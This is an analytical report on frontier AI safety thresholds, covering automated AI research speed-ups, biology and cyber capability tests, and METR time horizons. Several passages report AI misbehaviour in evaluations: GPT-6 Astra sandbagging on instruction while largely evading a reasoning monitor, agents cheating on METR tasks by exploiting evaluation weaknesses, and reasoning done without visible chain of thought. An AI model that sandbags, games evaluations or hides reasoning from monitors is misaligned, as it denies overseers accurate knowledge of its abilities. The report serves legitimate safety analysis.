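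An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the old rate of progress required staff and experiment compute each to grow by 40% a year. Their combined effect also grew by 40% a year, just enough to offset the growing difficulty. If methods improve three times as fast, the difficulty grows three times as fast, and the combined effect must grow by a factor of 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 2.7 a year. Hiring and hardware still supply a factor of 1.4, so AI must supply the remaining factor of about two. Because the combined effect depends on the square root of labour, the uplift to labour has to grow nearly fourfold in a year. An uplift that starts at nine would have to reach about 13 after three months and 18 after six.

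After several months of faster progress at Anthropic, Cotra estimates that a tenfold uplift or so is needed, though she calls the figure very uncertain. She compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, because a team loses time to coordination and cannot divide every task. Anthropic probably could not have gained as much by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

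The uplift estimate covers all of a researcher's work, including choosing which experiment to run and interpreting the result, so an employee who writes code ten times as fast does not necessarily have a tenfold uplift. If coding took half of the working day and AI made it instantaneous, the employee would work only twice as fast overall.

### When the loop speeds up by itself

Better AI does more research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the consequences of advanced AI, express this as a number, usually written *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency here means how much useful AI work a company gets from the same hardware.

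Suppose AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency also doubles the amount of research done each month. If *r* is exactly one, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort, but the company now has twice as many AI researchers, so it takes the same time as the last. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if *r* is greater than one, and more time if *r* is less than one, even though the researchers are still getting better.

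With a first doubling of 12 months and an *r* of two, the next doublings take about eight and a half months, then six, then four. In theory, an endless series of doublings would fit into less than three and a half years, but in reality any acceleration would end once software approached the limits of what the hardware can do. With an *r* of one half, the doublings after the first take 24 months, then 48, then 96.

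Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), where they judged that *r* would probably be above one when AI first automated AI research. The evidence behind such estimates is thin. A year earlier, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated a value below one for the chess program Stockfish and above one for several other kinds of software, all with wide uncertainty. None of these programs is much like a modern AI system. A count of efficiency gains may also understate the returns, because AI is improving at tasks that people do not yet know how to measure.

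Davidson and Tom Houlden built a fuller model for Forethought in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They varied three uncertain quantities: the initial speed-up from automation, the value of *r*, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. In the model, *r* falls as software approaches those limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same period. These estimates depend on the ranges they chose for the three quantities, largely by judgment.

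The case for a threshold holds even if *r* is below one. Automation would still cause a jump in the rate of progress, though the jump would fade, and a year or two at several times the old speed could be enough to overwhelm a company's oversight. If *r* is above one, waiting is more dangerous because the time available to respond would shrink with every step.

### Whether a shortage of computing power would slow the loop

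Researchers learn much of what they know about AI by running experiments, which use the same scarce chips as training. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 had gone to experiments, and far less to the final training of released models. If a company had a million automated researchers and no extra chips, most of them might be left waiting for hardware. In *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research in general needs equipment and experiments as well as thought, so automating the thought speeds it up much less than one might expect.

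Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of one gives the square-root rule above, under which more labour always helps. If the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input limits how much adding the other can help. In the table, the inputs have equal weights at the starting point, and experiment compute stays at its expected level.

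| Elasticity | Labour needed for methods to improve three times as fast | Greatest speed-up that labour alone can give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | About 12 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | Impossible | 2 times |

A modest change in the elasticity determines whether automation is transformative or merely useful. At 0.83, the labour needed for the doubling in Anthropic's example rises only from nine times to about twelve, and the limit on what extra labour can achieve is still far off. At 0.5, even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could not produce the doubling.

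Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and fitted it in two ways. The first counts all experiment compute equally and gave an elasticity well above one, meaning that labour can readily replace compute. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. It gave an elasticity close to zero, which would make computing power a severe bottleneck.

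Their data cannot show which version is right, because they cover only four companies, whose staff and hardware tended to grow together. The disagreement is about whether lessons from small models hold for large ones. If they usually do, automated researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. If many important effects appear only at full size, the researchers will need large experiments, which take more computing power as models grow.

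Davidson replied to the bottleneck argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He pointed out that better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. More capable researchers could also design more informative experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and pursue ideas that need little testing. Economists' usual estimates of the elasticity come from industries where the ratio of labour to equipment changes moderately, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when labour grows a thousandfold and becomes much more skilled.

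The first reply is weaker if experiments have to be close to full size. Companies have generally used efficiency gains to train more capable models rather than to run the old ones more cheaply, so the cost of a full-size experiment may stay the same or rise. The reply about better experiments is stronger, because human researchers waste a lot of computing power on ideas that fail, though no one knows how much of that waste a superhuman researcher could avoid.

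METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, largely because of AI. If this is right, and compute grew no faster than it would have otherwise, the finding is hard to reconcile with an elasticity as low as 0.5, at least with equal weights. There could still be a higher ceiling. An elasticity of 0.83 would allow today's acceleration but keep the rate of improvement in methods below 32 times the old rate.

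A threshold would still be necessary with such a ceiling, since even a much smaller speed-up could create the problems developers fear. The ceiling would also make hardware more important. If compute is the bottleneck, whoever has the most chips gains the most from automated research, and a smaller company or state that stole the model would gain less.

### The criticism of OpenAI's Critical level

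*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, argues that OpenAI's higher threshold comes too late, cannot be measured and leaves OpenAI to judge itself. OpenAI itself labels the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator, one that shows a change only after it has happened. If the "several months" for which the speed-up must last means six, the company would make two and a half years' progress at the 2024 rate before the indicator was met, and more counting the months in which research was speeding up. The critique puts the total at about three years and expresses doubt that acceleration would stop at five times.

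This part of the criticism is largely right. A threshold that requires development to stop should come before the event that makes stopping urgent, and a sustained fivefold speed-up could well be that event. OpenAI's other indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent, is supposed to give earlier notice, but the notice might be short because such an agent would already do research better than the best people. The High level comes much earlier, though the only safeguard OpenAI specifies for it in this category is better security.

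Anthropic's doubling threshold gives an earlier warning, partly because the company can act on progress that it expects but has not yet observed. However, a doubling is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. The critique cites an Epoch AI estimate of how fast training methods improve, with a 95% range from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and infers that even a fivefold acceleration might lie within the uncertainty. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, so a fivefold change should be easier to detect than a twofold one. But the estimate covers only the main stage of training, and many recent gains have come from later stages that researchers measure even less well. It would be hard for OpenAI to act both sooner and on clearer evidence if it relied on measurements of pace.

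The complaint about definitions is easier to accept. OpenAI does not specify how large a generational improvement is, or how to decide that a new step equals the one from o1 to o3. It also sets no test for a superhuman research scientist. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether a model had reached the Critical level, with no agreed way to settle it. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025, OpenAI had also not specified which safeguards would satisfy the Critical standard, so the length of any pause depends partly on how strict a standard the company sets for itself.

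The critique proposes instead that development halt when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months, with an independent body making the judgment. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, here 50%. A good researcher needs roughly two months to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts, though the critique acknowledges that the number is somewhat arbitrary. Outsiders could check whether a model had passed this threshold, and it could trigger a halt before research had sped up. But success on long test tasks may not speed up research, particularly if computing power is the bottleneck. The threshold would work better as an additional early indicator than as a replacement for measuring progress.

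An internal group of OpenAI leaders makes a recommendation about the threshold, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The critique found that in OpenAI's safety report for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside organisation had evaluated. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that METR and three other organisations would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. This gives outsiders a much closer view, but OpenAI still makes the decision about the threshold.

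Google's policy, like OpenAI's, relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability, according to the online analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final determination. The company must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. This requirement applies only after Anthropic itself concludes that the model crosses the threshold, though its oversight trust can request a review in other cases.

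## Tests of weapons and cyberattack capability

To check whether a model has crossed a weapons threshold, testers have to rely on examinations of the model, exercises with specialists, and controlled trials with volunteers, because no company can watch a government build a weapon with its model. How much these tests reveal about a state-backed team depends on how closely they resemble the real task. They resemble it much less in biology than in computer security.

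### Three test designs

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers score the same way for every model. It is easy to repeat, and human experts can take the same test for comparison. In biology, a high score means a model has knowledge that a state programme may be short of. It does not show that the programme's staff could use that knowledge, since explaining why an experiment failed is easier than making it succeed. A cyber benchmark can be closer to a real attack. A model that breaks into a copy of a widely used program has done much of what an attacker would do, apart from reaching the victim and avoiding notice.

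In expert red-teaming, specialists either work with a model on an open-ended problem or supervise it while it works alone, and then judge the result. These specialists resemble the staff of a state programme more than anyone else a company can recruit. But there are few of them, and they have hours or days for a project that a state could spend years on. The tests usually have no comparison group, so someone has to estimate what the specialists would have achieved without the model.

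In a randomised uplift trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without a model, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the model. This is the only one of the three designs that measures uplift directly. However, it needs many participants, and there are too few world-leading virologists to fill two groups. Researchers instead recruit novices and compare the model with the internet, which is a poor substitute for the colleagues and records of a government laboratory. Stronger models are also available by the time the results appear.

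### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

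Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large reduction in success or an increase to about 2.6 times the internet group's rate.

Other results suggest that AI may have helped modestly. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. In an analysis added afterwards, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical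 task 1.42-fold, but the 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect.

The result is uncertain partly because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against an enormous effect on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

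The participants also got less out of the models than an expert might have. The models often recommended the wrong materials, which a novice would struggle to notice. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A state programme's biologists could catch more of the errors and ask better questions, but they already know how to grow cells, the skill the models helped with most. The trial therefore doesn't show whether trained staff would gain more or less than the novices did.

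The other limitation is that most of the trial used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which were all several generations old by late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

### Biology: the lower threshold

Anthropic defines two weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

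In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, as it had already done with Claude Opus 5. This was partly a precaution, because good results in Anthropic's quick biology tests do not show that the risk is high, as the company had acknowledged in February.

OpenAI reached a similar position on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, and published more of the numbers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, reports four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The expert mark in the table is roughly the 80th-percentile expert's score, except in the third test, where it is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn.

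| Test | Expert mark | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge rarely written down (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as passes and treats Astra as High in biology. One of those passes depends entirely on how refusals are scored. OpenAI trains its models to decline some dangerous questions, and it counts each refusal as a correct answer to get an upper limit on what the model knows. SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the virology questions, excludes refused questions and got 57.8% for a pre-release version of Astra. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests are now too easy to show differences between strong models, and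 it accepts that laboratory trials could eventually change its conclusion.

### Biology: the higher threshold

CB-2 matters more for states, and Anthropic's confidence that its models fall short of it has been declining. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. A model below CB-2 can therefore still give a state programme considerable help. Anthropic also placed the next version, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2, again with some uncertainty.

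Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, but Fable has stronger biology and cyber safeguards so that anyone can use it. The Mythos results are more relevant to what a state could do with stolen weights, since a thief could remove the safeguards from either version.

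The main published evidence on Mythos 5.2 comes from an exercise with specialists. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of it. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. In a scenario about rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 working days.

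No submission has ever scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. This counts against the very large uplift that those figures would suggest on their own, given that 16 hours is only two working days. Mythos 5.2 did well at reviewing literature and running calculations, but poorly at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. A programme would need a world-leading specialist for those judgements, so the results support Anthropic's decision. The results also show how much time a competent team could save on work that doesn't need such a specialist.

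Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch" in advance the day a model reaches it. Each new model does moderately better than the last, and Anthropic then judges whether the results as a whole cross the threshold. He wants to know what score would have crossed it. He also expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and a sudden jump in ability to follow.

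He has a good point about timing. If the jump comes from a new way of using a model, it could happen after release, when the company has finished its exercise. Repeating the exercise on every model would catch a jump that came from training, provided that the specialists used the model well. They might not, because the teams working with Mythos 5.2 reported significant operational problems that may have come from the software around the model. Another critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points to Anthropic's reliance on labour-intensive exercises. The newest automated CB-2 test it found dated from May 2026. Automated tests would let a company check more often, including between releases.

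OpenAI relies on automated tests for the equivalent decision and states its pass marks. It asked Astra to predict the results of laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses, mostly from unpublished data. Astra missed all four pass marks. It came closest in a test on viruses that carry genes into cells, scoring 0.528 against a pass mark of 0.600. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.529. In a test on how mutations change a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 against a pass mark of 0.60.

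This meets part of Mowshowitz's complaint, since readers can see how far away the line is. But OpenAI describes the marks as preliminary and difficult to set, and it based them largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Designing a weapon also takes much more than predicting how a protein behaves. A model could help a state's experts with the planning even if it failed these tests, and passing them doesn't mean it would be of much use in a laboratory.

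### British cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. Its simpler tests each require one skill, such as finding and exploiting a single weakness. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tests of this kind. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

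A real attack requires many skills in sequence, so AISI also built simulated company networks. One requires 32 steps from first exploration to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 completed steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In a second simulation, which includes industrial equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck before it reached the industrial part.

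A newer version of Mythos Preview soon overcame that failure. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the model completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in three of ten.

AISI also measures time horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found a similar result by combining many cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

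The simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones, but how much this matters depends on the attacker. Each test starts with the model already inside the network. This matters less for a state, which often has people who can obtain that first access. The networks also have no defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. That may matter less for a criminal who wants a quick ransom than for an intelligence agency, which usually hopes to stay unnoticed for months. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small and weakly defended company networks, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

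### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's Critical level is about what AISI's simulations left out: attacks on well-defended systems, and on many of them, without human help.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule this out for Astra. It had reached that view only the night before, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments. It had rated none of its earlier models above High. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, quotes Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, as saying he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution". On 18 August, OpenAI still called its evidence preliminary. It made the designation on 1 September, after more tests and a partial pause in Astra's development, and released the model two days later.

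The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores come from the system card; OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*; noze's online summary, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*; and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that tested the model in cooperation with OpenAI. The highest scores are for Astra without the safeguards that ordinary customers face.

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
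|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into attacks | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | The same for 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ends | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws in varied software into attacks | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, at the first attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
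| Sandbox Bench | Defeat 22 protective components similar to those in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Achieve 226 security objectives on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attacks in ten scenarios | 59% | 27% |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is the least informative result, because OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled from memory. The test with recent flaws guards against this. The two scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI reports the newer test as a rate of complete attacks, whereas ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress and combines five attempts. The lower score on the newer test therefore does not show that memory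 accounts for the rest of the 100%. A comparison with Astra's predecessor is more informative. On flaws that neither model could have studied, Astra did more than three times as well. During the test, it also found two flaws that the software's makers did not know about.

The expert-led assessments are stronger evidence because they closely follow the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the software and ordinary research tools. They watched for safety problems and checked results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke through the defences of a widely used browser in 29 hours. When the specialists found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, they asked for an attack on the official release, and Astra produced one in another 12 hours. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, using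 flaws it had discovered itself.

Irregular's results are less clear-cut. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of Astra's browser attacks worked only because a layer of protection had been switched off for the test. Astra also solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. Its success rate at avoiding detection was 52%, compared with 51% for its predecessor.

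OpenAI's successes show that Astra can defeat strong defences at least sometimes, and Irregular's failures cannot disprove that. But the successes do not show that Astra can defeat "many" well-defended systems, as the threshold requires. OpenAI had to generalise from a few demonstrations and a broad rise in scores. I think that was reasonable for a safety decision, because waiting for proof on many critical systems would mean developing many dangerous attacks first.

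For a state short of expert hackers, the important change is that an attack requires less labour. Astra broke into the browser and the operating system within a day or two each, using up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, and Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as it did with Astra's predecessor. The score for avoiding detection was unchanged, which suggests that an intelligence agency would still want its own people for the parts of an operation that must go unnoticed. None of these tests measures uplift directly, since nobody has run a randomised trial with professional state hackers.

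### Why it is harder to rule an ability out

One working attack proves that a model can produce one. But a model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, the testers used it badly, the test was faulty, or the model held back. To show that a model lacks an ability, testers have to rule out the other three explanations.

A model can fail every challenge in a small test by chance, even if it is capable of succeeding. If the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's test were a random sample of very difficult targets, and Astra could defeat 35% of such targets, it would still fail all seven about one time in twenty. Attackers can also try more often than testers. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts will fail ten attempts in a row about 90% of the time, but a state could easily afford to run it 300 times, which would give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

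Once a test is saturated, meaning that models get nearly everything right, its results can no longer support a reassuring conclusion. Only six tasks in AISI's collection of shorter cyber tests take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Its scores show that it can do at least that much, but they provide almost no evidence of its upper limit. OpenAI dropped the cyber tests it had used for its High level because they were also saturated.

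But hard tests can also fail to measure what they should. In one that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick which of five designed proteins would attach to a target. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and the generally stronger Astra scored zero, which is hard to explain as a loss of biological knowledge. Some unfinished versions of the models had also inferred from a label in the test software that each set had only one right answer.

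Tests can also understate what a model can do. In its shorter tests, AISI limits how much text a model may process so that it can compare results across years, and it acknowledges that this understates what the newest models can do. Its network simulations allow 40 times as much text, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. Negative results can also go out of date quickly. AISI found that Mythos Preview could not complete the second simulation, but that finding was out of date by the following month, although no new model had been released. A state that had stolen the weights could retrain the model for its own purposes, build better tools around it and keep trying for years.

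Finally, a model might recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI checked whether Astra could do this by telling it to underperform. On questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On programming tasks, the monitor caught none. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

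AISI's tests of Astra help explain the change. The model followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for its predecessor. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, so there may be less for a monitor to read. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

A model that can sandbag does not necessarily do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that the evidence on sandbagging comes largely from tests in which the company instructed Astra to evade its monitors. When OpenAI told the model to underperform and mentioned that a monitor was watching, without asking it to hide, Astra did not conceal what it was doing. Nothing in these results suggests that it failed the biology tests deliberately. Still, a low score used to be fairly good evidence of low ability, and its value now depends on a separate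 judgment about whether the model was trying.

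## Tests of the ability to do AI research

Testing whether a model can do AI research should be easier than testing whether it can help build a weapon. AI companies do this research every day, so they can give a model real pieces of the work and compare it with their own staff, without making anything dangerous. The difficulty is in scoring the results. Testers can easily score tasks with a clear goal, such as making a program run faster, but models improve quickly at these tasks, and by 2026 the best models had finished most of the ones available. A model's choice of which research is worth doing is much harder to score, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and experts disagree in the meantime.

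### Timed tasks and replications

METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of AI systems with professional researchers. It contains seven research engineering problems, such as speeding up training code or predicting the best settings for a large training run from small experiments. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting point, and 1 meant matching a reference solution prepared in advance.

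With two hours per problem, the best AI agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high. The agents could try many ideas quickly but gained much less from extra time than the experts did. A single average score would have hidden this difference, which is one reason METR later measured how long a task a model can handle.

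In replication tests, a model tries to reproduce the results of a published paper. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses 20 machine-learning papers, divides the work into 8,316 separately graded items, and requires the model to write all the code itself. The best agent earned 21% of the marks. On a subset of three papers, people who had or were pursuing a machine-learning PhD scored 41% after 48 hours, and OpenAI's o1 scored 27%. On CORE-Bench, an easier test in which the model receives the original code and has to get it running, the best scores rose from about 20% to near the maximum in 15 months.

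These tests cover much of a research engineer's daily work. However, someone else has already chosen the question and established that the method works, so a high score shows that a model can carry out a research plan but gives little evidence of whether it could have come up with one.

### How a time horizon is computed

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. They paid people to do varied tasks, mostly in software and including those from RE-Bench, and estimated each task's length from the times of those who succeeded. They then gave the same tasks to AI models.

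Next comes the fitted curve. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve for each model, which predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The curve can be written as

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)*

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. To find the 80% horizon, METR reads off the task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

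The table applies the formula to two invented models, with *k* set to one for simplicity.

| Time a skilled person needs | Model with a 16-hour horizon | Model with a 64-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 98% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 94% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 20% | 50% |

The model with a 16-hour horizon at a 50% success rate has a horizon of only four hours at an 80% success rate. This matters for automated research because a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised needs it to succeed much more than half the time.

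A 16-hour time horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing work that would take a person 16 hours. When it succeeds, it usually takes much less time than the person would. The term can suggest that the model is able to work alone for 16 hours, a misunderstanding that METR (2026) has tried to correct. The person in the comparison is often new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues checked some real software repairs, their contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. A company's own researchers know its code well, so a task that takes an outsider two days might take one of them an afternoon.

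In the 2025 paper, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That trend made time horizons one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. As it continued, the models' horizons soon exceeded the length of METR's longest tasks.

### Why the tasks no longer bound the best models

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Tokenfeed reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks were long enough to test a model this strong. METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

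On one-hour tasks, for example, the invented models' success rates differ by only about four percentage points, and a few faulty tasks could hide a difference that small. Only long tasks separate the models clearly. Suppose the collection has five tasks that take a person 32 hours each. The weaker model has a one in three chance of solving each, and the stronger model has a two in three chance. The weaker model will still solve at least three of the five about 21% of the time, and the stronger model will solve fewer than three just as often. Five tasks therefore cannot reliably distinguish two models whose horizons differ fourfold.

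Estimates for earlier models were uncertain too. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR switched to a larger set of tasks that included more long ones. This raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Opus 4.5 by 11%, and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. In March, METR reported that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Estimates for older models changed less, because those models fail enough of the tasks to show where their limits are.

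Such corrections hardly affect the long-run trend. If horizons double every seven months, an error of 55% changes when a model reaches a given horizon by a little over four months. The corrections matter far more to a company that has to decide whether its newest model is above or below a threshold.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, notes that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that Anthropic rated at more than 40 hours of expert work. It infers that the model's time horizon is probably above 40 hours. Three tasks are weak evidence, though, because the invented model with a 16-hour horizon would solve at least two of three 40-hour tasks about one time in five.

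Other tests gave similar results. In MirrorCode, which METR built with Epoch AI, a model has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes agents completing versions of this task that would take people weeks. METR also examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally, and set the agents eight open-ended challenges. It found that agents could do work that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were significantly weaker when a task required strategic judgement.

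A model that finishes a week-long programming project may therefore still be unable to do a day of research that involves deciding what to try next. Success rates can also overstate ability unless someone checks how the model got its results. When METR inspected successful runs, it found that the agent had cheated in some of the longer tasks, for example by exploiting a weakness in the evaluation.

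*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and so without giving a monitor any reasoning to read. It puts the 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same project's earlier median forecast was that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. These horizons are not comparable with METR's, because models use written reasoning for almost all hard research tasks. Astra is close to exhausting this collection of tasks as well.

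### Anthropic's test of standing in for researchers

Anthropic has tried to test more directly for its own threshold, which requires that models be able to replace all of its research staff. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives the scores from a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%.

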